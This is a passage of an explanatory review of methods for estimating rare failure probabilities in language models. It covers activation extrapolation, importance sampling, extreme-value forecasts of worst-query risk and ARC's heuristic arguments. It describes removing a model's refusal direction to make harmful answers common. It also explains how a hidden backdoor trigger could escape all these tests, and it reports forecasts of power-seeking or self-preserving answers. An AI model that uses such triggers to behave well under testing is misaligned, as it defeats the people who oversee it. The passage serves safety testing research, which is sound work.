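1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record, for each, the final list of 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits.
2. Shift, rescale and mix these numbers so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
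3. Find the shortest vector in the whitened space that would make the target token win. If the whitened numbers did follow a bell curve, this would be the likeliest way for it to win.
4. Split each of the n recorded vectors into a part a, which lies along the direction of that shortest vector, and a part b, which is everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

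With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the target wins only if a is very large and b is also unusual, and that two of the recorded vectors have a suitable a while two others have a suitable b. The target never won in an actual run, but it wins in four of the combinations, so QLD's estimate is about 10⁻⁹. For any given b, the values of a that let the target win form a single interval, so a computer can sort the a's once and look up how many fall inside each interval instead of checking billions of combinations one by one.

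QLD assumes that a and b are independent, the same assumption as in the three-neuron example. Whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is weaker. For instance, a might be large only on inputs that end in a period, and b suitable only on inputs that end in a question mark. The target would then never win, but QLD would combine large values of a with suitable values of b and estimate a positive probability.

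### What won

Both searches beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, which did barely better than guessing the same value for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond less to individual tokens and more to combinations of them, which only MHIS can exploit. The ranking was the same when they scored the methods by squared error on a logarithmic scale.

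Results varied a lot between distributions, which the average doesn't show. MHIS did better on the random hexadecimal strings and the "A for American" lists, while ITGIS did much better on the Spanish distribution. When a listener asked about the huge spread in QLD's scores, Hilton answered that some distributions may be much harder than others.

Wu (2025), in the Harvard undergraduate thesis *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, conceded that the baselines QLD had beaten were "quite weak". The two searches that beat QLD were not especially strong either. ARC's researchers wrote that more advanced sampling methods such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo might have outperformed both, and that they hadn't tried these methods because activation extrapolation interested them more. A more thorough comparison might well have shown QLD further behind.

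David Matolcsi, who had contributed some of the theory behind the experiment, considered the result negative. When a reader of his 2025 post suggested that the paper showed ARC's approach getting results, he replied that it was a nice paper, but that the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He added that these were only the first experiments and did not settle anything, but that nobody should count them in the approach's favor. In October 2025, Hilton described black-box methods as "kind of in the lead".

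### Why extrapolation fell short

The researchers first tried to model the logits with a bell curve. According to Hilton, the curve fitted the bulk of the data but not the tails, and only the tails matter for rare events. Most of the benefit came from cutting the data into two pieces, so they dropped the curve. When they added it back for just one piece, the results got worse.

They also tried calculating the mean and covariance of the activations layer by layer, starting from the inputs, which was closer to what ARC wanted in the long run. Wu reports that this did poorly because the activations were far from bell-shaped, especially for input distributions with few possible tokens. With hexadecimal strings, for example, the last token can take only a few values, so the activations at that position probably fall into clumps.

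That left QLD as the best of the extrapolations. Its main weakness is the assumption that a and b are independent. If they aren't, running the model on more inputs reduces the estimate's variance but not its bias. QLD also uses only the end of the network. One listener asked in what sense it was white-box, since it seemed to use only the model's outputs. Hilton replied that it works on the last hidden layer, which differs from the logits by a linear transformation, and that the methods he hoped for would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

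The benchmark may have favored the searches. The target's logit responds to small changes in the input, so a gradient nearly always gives some indication of where to look next. The benchmark's tokens are also independent, which makes D(x) easy to calculate, and ITGIS can't run without that independence. Tokens in real prompts depend on one another. Testers could draw realistic prompts from a second language model, but the researchers would then have to adapt the searches, while GLD and QLD would work unchanged.

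A single forbidden token is also not much of a danger, since a developer could filter it out. People worry more about failures that involve long replies or actions in the world. Wu and Hilton acknowledge this, but note that formal definitions can cover more behaviors than one might expect. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can be formally defined as the event that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES".

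### Training a model to lower the estimate

Wu and Hilton still preferred activation extrapolation after the experiment, because importance sampling is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training and returns zero whenever the search fails. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, similar to the hash cases described earlier.

Wu and Hilton's other reason for estimating the probability of misbehavior was that a developer could train the model to lower the estimate. They suggested this as an alternative to adversarial training, whose protection often doesn't generalize. A model trained to resist one kind of search for bad inputs may still misbehave on inputs found by another.

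With importance sampling, the estimate is a weighted sum over the failing inputs that the search has found. Training can lower it only by changing what the model does on those inputs, which is weighted adversarial training. If the search finds nothing, there is nothing to train on. Activation extrapolation avoids this problem. In the GLD example, training could push the average gap from −12 to −14, which would put zero seven standard deviations away and lower the estimate from about 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻¹². In this sense, adversarial training is a special case of lowering an estimate, where the estimator works by search.

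The proposal has two problems. Gradient descent needs an estimate that changes smoothly as the weights change, but QLD's estimate is a count divided by n², which moves in jumps. GLD's formula is smooth, but GLD was hardly better than a constant guess. Training also exploits flaws in an estimate, and QLD's obvious flaw is that it assumes a and b are independent. If a and b are both suitable on the same one input in 10,000, and never otherwise, training could push QLD's estimate below 10⁻⁸ while leaving the true rate near 10⁻⁴.

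Wu and Hilton did not try this kind of training. The nearest test is a separate experiment in Wu's thesis, on small recurrent networks (networks that read their input one item at a time) trained to pick out the second-largest number in a list. A network's accuracy on a fixed set of examples changes in jumps as its weights change, so ordinary training uses a smooth substitute, cross-entropy loss. Wu instead derived an estimate of accuracy that varies smoothly with the weights and trained the networks to increase it. These networks were often more accurate than networks trained on cross-entropy, although some sampling-based objectives did better still. This is decent evidence that an estimate can serve as a training target, but the networks were tiny and the behavior was common.

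Latent adversarial training already works without inputs that make the model fail. The Alignment Research Center describes it as roughly equivalent to sampling from a crude model of the activations that adds random noise to the observed values. A better model of the activations could therefore improve training as well as estimates.

### The same benchmark, scored differently

In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with the same models, distributions and true probabilities, and got a different ranking. They objected to the formula axᶜ + b because fitting its constants requires the true probabilities, and a tester who had those wouldn't need an estimator. They also found a bug in the public code for QLD, which wrongly rejected some vectors that made the target win when it searched for the shortest one. Fixing the bug improved QLD's scores, so it accounted for part of QLD's deficit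 in 2024.

They designed a new loss to score the raw estimates, which stays finite when an estimate is zero. An adjustable setting controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. One value penalizes the two about equally, and another gives nearly the same loss that Wu and Hilton used. The table shows some of the results with the balanced setting, where a lower loss is better. The last column shows the results for a new method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS).

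| Distribution | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 1 | 118 | 539 | 53 | 35 |
| hex | 4 | 309 | 1,520 | 46 | 134 |
| camel | 1 | 660 | 149 | 126 | 15 |
| camel | 4 | 1,167 | 561 | 91 | 13 |
| colon | 1 | 127 | 279 | 58 | 6 |
| colon | 4 | 152 | 768 | 34 | 11 |

QLD beats both searches in every row. The searches often find no triggering input for the rarest tokens and return zero, which this loss penalizes heavily. A tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3, while an estimate of zero for a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 330. The size of that penalty depends partly on a chosen constant, but the rankings stayed the same when Parulekar and Liu varied it over four orders of magnitude.

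The original scoring was reasonable, since it measured how much information each method's estimates contained for someone able to calibrate them. For a real safety test, though, the uncalibrated number is closer to what matters. A tester could perhaps calibrate on more common events, whose probabilities sampling can measure. Parulekar and Liu tuned their own method this way.

None of the methods was accurate. If every token had the same error, a loss of 34 would mean the estimates were wrong by a factor of about 360, and the best score in the table would mean a factor of about 24. A few very bad estimates probably account for much of the loss. The measurements of the true probabilities are also uncertain at the bottom of the range, by about 48% for a token with probability 10⁻⁹, because it came up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

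GA-AMLS applies multi-level splitting to the whitened activations instead of to inputs. It works with 2,000 activation vectors and in each round keeps the 40% that bring the target closest to winning, so estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds (0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰). It then copies the survivors and varies the copies with random moves drawn from a fitted distribution that has fatter tails than a bell curve. In tuning, the bell curve typically gave about five times the loss.

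This method still needs an assumption about the tails, and it treats the whitened numbers as independent when it fits the curve. On the hexadecimal strings the curve fitted badly, and some estimates were far too low. The vectors that GA-AMLS reaches may also not correspond to any actual text. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a guarantee.

QLD tends to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, while GA-AMLS estimates are closer to the truth on average but vary more. QLD performs better under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, including the one from 2024. A developer who prefers false alarms to missed catastrophes might therefore choose QLD even though it is less accurate.

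Coefficient Giving partly supported this work, which is the sort of follow-up the 2025 call had invited, though the paper doesn't name the grant. The work weakens the negative result a good deal, since methods that read activations now lead on the benchmark that had counted against them. But both methods learn the shape of the activations by running the model on samples, so they do less to support ARC's larger hope of working out that shape from the weights. Wu tried this with a layer-by-layer calculation but had to abandon it, and ARC has since moved to simpler networks. Parulekar and Liu also tested nothing bigger than the original four layers.

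### From single tokens to whole replies

Other researchers have moved to larger models by estimating a different quantity. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random choices lead to a bad reply, using the model's internals to decide how to allocate its samples.

Suppose the model starts 100 replies to one prompt, each standing for 1% of the probability. After a few words, the activations suggest that 98 of them are ordinary and two might become harmful. The method then continues 50 copies from each group. The 50 copies of the two suspicious replies share their 2%, so each stands for 0.04%. If five of them end in a harmful reply and no others do, the estimate is 0.2%. With several checkpoints, the probability each copy stands for can become very small.

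Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method sorts the replies. If the activations are a poor guide, the estimate becomes noisier but stays right on average, whereas QLD can be consistently wrong if its assumption fails. The method also needs no extra training, and the same replies can be reused if the definition of a bad reply changes. But it counts only bad replies that the model has written, so if no copy ends in one, the estimate is zero.

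## Forecasting rare failures from observed behavior

Among prompts that pass a safety test, one may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and another once in a billion. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 use such differences to estimate failure rates too low for naive sampling to measure. Researchers tested them on working chatbots and harmful requests rather than on single tokens from tiny models.

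### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a deployment much larger than the test. They define "worst-query risk" as the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Suppose a developer measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 prompts, and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, between the top 1 in 100 prompts and the top 1 in 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability will be about 10⁻² among 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻¹ among 100,000. The developer has probably not seen a single harmful answer, but can forecast that a deployment with 100,000 such prompts will include one that elicits a harmful answer about one time in ten.

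The method turns each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the assumption is that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries. In the example, every tenfold increase in n raises the score by ln 2, or about 0.69.

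Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of records, gives a reason to expect a straight line. If the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution must be one of three types. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially, so its logarithm follows a straight line. The theory does not determine which type applies to a chatbot's scores. The line would understate the worst prompts if the scores had a heavier tail than the Gumbel, and overstate them if the tail ended at a ceiling. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the smooth curves along which language models improve with more training. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mostly on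 how well it has performed.

The researchers' main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would help with anything wrote 100,000 queries about each one, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To reduce computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass per query.

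The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel line, and a low forecast gives a developer false confidence.

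A model can give the same harmful instructions in many ways, so a fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or more answers per query and checking them for a telltale keyword. When no test query produced the keyword even half the time but some later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by about a factor of ten on average, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts based on a bell curve. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do when it acts on its own.

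This is decent evidence that the tail of the scores often has a regular shape. The method also depends on that shape continuing past the test, and the experiments never went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment is a millionfold increase. Because the line depends on so few points, a single query can change the forecast a lot. If the highest probability in the example had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a line through the two points would put the worst of 100,000 prompts at about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 10.

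The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a hidden trigger can make the forecast badly wrong. If one query in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, and the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary queries. The forecast might then put the worst-query risk among ten million queries at 10⁻⁶, when the true figure is almost certainly 1. The theory doesn't prevent this error because it describes what happens as samples grow very large, and 1,000 queries is far too few for this model.

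### Making harmful answers common enough to count

For each prompt, Angell and colleagues estimate how often a randomly sampled answer from the model is harmful. They use importance sampling, drawing answers from a less safe copy of the model that gives harmful ones often enough to count, rather than searching for worse prompts.

For harmful requests, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtract the average activations on one set from the average on the other. The result is a "refusal direction", which largely controls whether the model turns a request down.
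2. Remove part of that direction from the activations while the model writes. The more the tester removes, the less the model refuses.
3. Keep the copy close to the original, either by blending the two models' next-word probabilities or by letting the copy write only the opening words and the original finish.
4. Use a tenth of the requests to choose the amount of steering, the blend and the handover point that should give the steadiest estimates.
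5. Sample answers from the copy, weight each harmful one by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy, and average over all the samples.

Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. In 500 samples the tester sees about 250 harmful answers, each weighted by 1/5,000, so the estimated failure rate for the original is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 10⁻⁴. Sampling the original directly would take 10,000 answers on average to see one failure.

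Real weights vary from answer to answer, and long answers make this worse because an answer's weight is a product with one factor per token. If a copy's probabilities differed from the original's by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight would be about 17,000. The handover in step 3 helps because every token the original writes has a factor of exactly 1.

On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 samples from the copy mostly agreed with 10,000 from the original. The Angell team reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and about 500 to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁴. They got similar results for flattery and made-up facts, with the largest gains where the behavior was rarest. But 10,000 samples cannot verify probabilities much below 10⁻⁴, and the comparison left out requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful answer. Some estimates are as low as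 5 × 10⁻¹², and nobody has checked those.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded this work, so at least one of its grantees studies rare failures. Open Philanthropy also funded the work.

Liu and colleagues reran the method as a baseline for their own and got much worse results. On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. These results are weak evidence about rare failures, because the true rates were between 0.25% and 4%. Naive sampling with the same budget, averaged over the same five runs, would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. In two categories, the altered copies gave harmful answers less often than the original model, so the steering evidently did not work.

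It did work in a second test, on a small model that writes children's stories. The failure was a toxic story, which had a probability of about 10⁻⁵, and 45% of the copy's stories were toxic. Even so, the estimates varied more from run to run than naive sampling estimates would have with the same 14,336 samples. The gain Angell and colleagues found probably depends on how well the copy suits the model and the failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids building a copy. It uses a random walk, broadly similar to the one in MHIS, that favors outputs with unusual scores, but its main experiments measured the readability of a story model's output.

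Importance sampling assumes that the copy can produce every kind of failure the original can. Blending in some of the original's probabilities guarantees this in principle, but in practice a kind of failure that the copy hardly ever produces will be missing from the samples, just as 333333 was in the six-digit example. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by setting the method up for very toxic stories, then lowering the toxicity threshold and reusing the samples. The error rose from 3% to 58%, because the copy had concentrated on the worst stories and skipped many of the milder ones. A tester who knows that the definition has changed can build a new copy, but can't do so for a kind of failure they never thought of.

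An estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the safety training. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for the worst paraphrase of it. Direct sampling supports the general pattern. With 100 answers drawn per request from Llama-3.1-8B, at least one was harmful for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

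Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the risk on queries they had not tested. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. With 30% of the paraphrases as the test set, this formula predicted the risk on the remaining 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had versions in both sets. The formula also gives zero chance of a risk above the highest in the test set, so it extrapolates less than the Gumbel line but cannot predict anything worse than the tester has already seen. They suggest feeding their estimates into the method of Jones and colleagues, which would remove that limit but require assuming the tail's shape.

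This method is likely to miss misbehavior that depends on a hidden trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the estimates apply to the wrong prompts. Steering is unlikely to expose the behavior either. If a model is set to misbehave starting in 2032, the date is what prevents the misbehavior in 2026, not refusal. Weakening its refusals would make it more likely to answer harmful requests, with no obvious effect on how it processes the date.

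### Extrapolating from an altered model

Pernice and Aranguri also start from a copy with the refusal direction removed. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026; a rollout is one complete reply) describes their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, which blends the copy's logits with the original model's at every token instead of reweighting the copy's answers. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 for the copy to 1 for the original. The blended model refuses more as α rises, and they observed that the logarithm of its compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line once the rate is below 50%. They fit that line where compliance is still common and extend it to α = 1.

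Suppose the blended model complies with a request 30% of the time at α = 0.45, 10% at 0.50, 3% at 0.55 and 1% at 0.60. The rate falls about tenfold for every 0.1 increase in α, so extending this trend to α = 1 gives about one in a million. Finding the starting point takes 10 replies at each setting and measuring the rates takes up to 100 at each, so the whole estimate needs fewer than a thousand replies. However, it extrapolates a long way from small counts. At α = 0.60 the tester expects one compliant reply in 100, and seeing two by chance would raise the estimate to about nine in a million.

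Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They kept the requests that the model refused 100 times in a row and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 tries. They measured how well each method told the two groups apart using AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher estimate to a random request the model complied with at least once than to a random one it never complied with. Their method matched naive sampling's score while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it beat importance sampling.

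The 30-fold figure therefore describes only how well prompts are ranked. A method whose estimates were all a thousand times too low would get the same AUROC, so the result can help decide which prompts deserve attention but doesn't establish that the probabilities are right. The comparison with importance sampling isn't decisive either, because Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the fully altered copy, whereas Angell and colleagues found that tuning the copy gave lower errors for every model they tried.

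The straight line has no theoretical basis, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere. When logits are blended, the log-probability of one fixed reply curves downward as α rises, so a line fitted at low α would overestimate it at α = 1. But compliance covers many possible replies, and adding up their probabilities can bend the curve upward. The two effects may roughly cancel for refusals, but there is no general reason they should.

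The method also needs an altered model in which the failure is common. Developers have one for ordinary harmful requests, because every chatbot has earlier versions with less safety training. But if a model misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears, the copy without refusals would behave just as well as the original on ordinary prompts. The tester would see no failures at any α, and the procedure would return a default of 10⁻⁶, whatever the true rate. A developer could train a copy to misbehave openly, but the tester would learn little from the path between that copy and the original about what happens when the trigger appears.

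Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to any test with a pass or fail result, including an automated search for harmful answers over several turns of conversation. If the test also picked its prompts at random, the estimate would cover rare inputs as well as rare replies. They haven't tried this, and it would still work only if the test could produce the trigger.

### What counts as black-box

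These methods differ widely in the access they need. RareTrap is at one end, since it needs only a model's replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. A separate model supplies a distribution of prompts, and the method moves in stages toward prompts that cause worse behavior, which in this study meant extreme use of computing resources. It can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. Because the researchers constructed the prompt distribution, the estimate is better suited to comparing models than to predicting how often users will cause the problem.

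| Access needed | Method | Where a failure has to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Naive sampling, RareTrap | In the model itself |
| Probabilities of chosen words | Jones and colleagues | Nowhere |
| Logits of the model and an altered copy | Pernice and Aranguri | In the blended models |
| Gradients | ITGIS, MHIS | In the model itself |
| Activations, to read | QLD, GA-AMLS | Nowhere |
| Activations, to read, plus replies | Liu and colleagues | In the model itself |
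| Activations, to change, plus probabilities | Angell and colleagues | In the altered copy |

Only the top two rows clearly fit the definition of a black-box method, and the second does so only if word probabilities count as outputs. An outside tester can use the second method if the company discloses those probabilities, or can use repeated sampling, which takes much more computation. The logit method looks black-box from the outside, but someone with access to the model's internals has to make the altered copy first. The name GA-AMLS makes that method sound more dependent on the model's internals than it is, because its gradients come from the fitted curve. Parulekar and Liu point out that it avoids the computationally expensive gradient calculations through the whole model that the two searches need.

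Both of the searches that Wu and Hilton ran require more than query access to a model, so they do not fit the black-box label that Coefficient Giving's 2025 guide gave to importance sampling. But importance sampling does not have to rely on gradients. It needs a source of failing examples and the ratio of two probabilities, and a tester could get both from outside the model, for example by having another model write the prompts.

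The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Pernice and Aranguri also rely on the interpretability finding that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. This finding helped with sampling by giving researchers an easy way to make failures common, whereas the funder had hoped that interpretability would improve activation extrapolation.

The same guide suggested that a mixture of black-box and white-box techniques might beat either alone, and Liu and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this. They ran their method with and without activations, keeping everything else the same. On one toxic-story prompt, the method was 0.38 times as efficient as naive sampling when it used only a judge's scores of the unfinished text to choose which replies to continue. The best version that used activations for the early choices was about 2.2 times as efficient as naive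 sampling. On the three categories of harmful request to Llama, using activations cut the error from 32%, 46% and 61% to 14%, 16% and 26%.

The story result is less precise than it looks, because the reference probability came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples and is uncertain by about 28%. Still, activations carried information about where a reply was heading before this was visible in the text. That advantage applies to replies the model might write to the prompt it is given, but all the methods in the table, including those that examine the model's internals, would miss a branch that no test prompt triggers, because none of them analyzes the weights.

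## Heuristic arguments and the goal of matching sampling

If no test prompt triggers a failure, the only evidence of it is in the model's weights. Since 2022, ARC has been working on a general theory for estimating a network's behavior from its weights, starting from how mathematicians guess at things they cannot prove.

### Guessing first and correcting later

A random number near a billion has about a 1 in 21 chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 being prime were independent events, both would happen about 1 time in 430. But a prime x is odd, which makes x + 2 odd too and so twice as likely to be prime. Other connections lower the estimate, and the best estimate is about 1 in 325, roughly 30% above the first. This example comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, who wanted to turn this style of reasoning into something a computer could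 do. Their main rule, the presumption of independence, is to treat two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, so the default estimate of E[XY] is E[X] · E[Y].

The proposed tool is a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ and returns a best guess, G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). It returns a default guess even when it has no arguments, whereas a proof checker confirms nothing until it receives a valid proof. That proof is conclusive, but new arguments can always change a heuristic estimate, and the estimator has to combine arguments that conflict.

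The Alignment Research Center gives a very small example in *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 statement of its research goals. A circuit reads three random bits and computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). To estimate how often it outputs 1:

1. Each bit is 1 half the time, so each bracket is 1 a quarter of the time.
2. With no further information, the estimator treats the brackets as independent and guesses 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
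3. An argument points out that x₂ appears in both brackets. Whenever the first bracket is 1, x₂ is already 1, so the second bracket depends only on x₃ and is 1 half the time.
4. The estimate rises to 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is correct, since only one of the eight possible inputs works.

The same reasoning applies to rare events. If a circuit outputs 1 only when 30 apparently unrelated bits are all 1, the estimate is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. If an argument then shows that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate doubles. Neither step requires running the circuit. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², while an argument can sometimes do so almost immediately.

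The method can fail badly if nobody notices a connection. Assuming independence also gives a 1 in 430 chance that x and x + 1 are both prime, but one of them is always even, so the true chance is zero. A correct argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the estimator guesses that their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the first guess was closer. Someone can usually mislead the estimator by choosing which true arguments to give it. The quality of an estimate therefore depends on how well the arguments were searched for.

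Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the parts, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt accepted hints about which correlations to track, but it often produced probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

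### What a proof would cost

ARC doesn't try to prove that a network is safe, although a proof would have to account for every connection. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024), which ARC helped fund, tested how far proofs can go. The researchers trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, which the models did with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They found that a model attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. They used this to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy, and measured the length of each proof by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed to check it.

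| Proof | FLOPs | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into three parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use nearly all of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the model reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation further weakened the guarantee much more. Of the 102 proof strategies tried, some of those that needed the least computation guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero.

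Gross and colleagues attribute the weak guarantees of short proofs to what they call compounding structureless errors. A short proof has to simplify the model, and each simplification introduces a small error. Suppose there are 100 such errors, each +1 or −1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10 in size. A proof can't assume this, so its bound must allow for a total of 100. The gap grows much faster when errors pass through several multiplied matrices. In one case the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

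The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concluded in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the proofs, that guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to rule out every way parts of the network might interact, including by accident, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, treating the digits of π as random predicts that a tenth of them are zeros, which matches what people observe, but proving this was out of reach in 2024. A heuristic argument assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. ARC's Gabriel Wu wrote one for the same small transformers, following the 95.3% proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them, and got estimates much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs did. But these transformers answer correctly nearly every time, so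 this is little evidence about whether such arguments work for rare behaviors.

Proofs may still be useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends converting an explanation from any interpretability method into a proof, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

### Surprise accounting

A heuristic argument does not come with a guarantee, so researchers need some other way to tell a good one from a bad one. ARC's suggestion is surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a behavior still is once you have the explanation. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads:

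total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

The first term counts everything in the explanation that could have been otherwise, which stops people from explaining a behavior by adding arbitrary detail.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that reads eight yes-or-no inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip that landed TRUE. Noting that the last gate is an OR adds one bit to the explanation, but it makes each TRUE less surprising, because an OR of two random values is TRUE three-quarters of the time.

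| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With the last pattern, one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. This explanation is a proof, but a good explanation need not be one. If a network has memorized a list of unrelated facts, the list itself may be the best explanation.

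A computer can check all 256 cases here. For a real network, researchers could measure the unexplained part only on inputs they had run, and a branch that activates on one input in a billion would almost never show up among those inputs. ARC expects to build explanations while a model trains, partly so that the explanations account for any backdoor that training introduces.

### A rule that failed

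ARC also tried to add to the properties that any good estimator should satisfy. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it could predict that its estimates tend to be too low, it should already have raised them.

Suppose an estimator has to guess the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no information, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the best guess for the sum is 90. Computing that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5. Before the computation, the estimator should have had no reason to expect the guess to go up rather than down.

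This principle is easy to accept but surprisingly hard to formalize. ARC first wrote it as a rule about the estimator's estimates of its own future estimates. But a program could satisfy that rule by recognizing questions about itself and giving the required answers as a special case, so the rule would not constrain how it estimates ordinary quantities.

ARC then tried a property it calls accuracy, which requires that an estimator's errors average zero over a class of problems and be uncorrelated with any simple predictor that the arguments supply. This was too strict in two test problems. The first was to estimate the average product of many correlated, normally distributed variables. Combining even two simple partial estimates as accuracy requires would be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The second was to estimate the permanent of a table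 of numbers, a sum of products that equals ad + bc for a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d). Combining three simple estimates accurately in the standard way could give a negative answer for a table with no negative entries, though the permanent of such a table can't be negative. Accuracy also ruled out a more sensible estimate that multiplies the simple estimates instead of adding them.

ARC rejected accuracy as a formal version of its principle, kept the principle, and left open how to state it correctly.

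### Sampling as the standard

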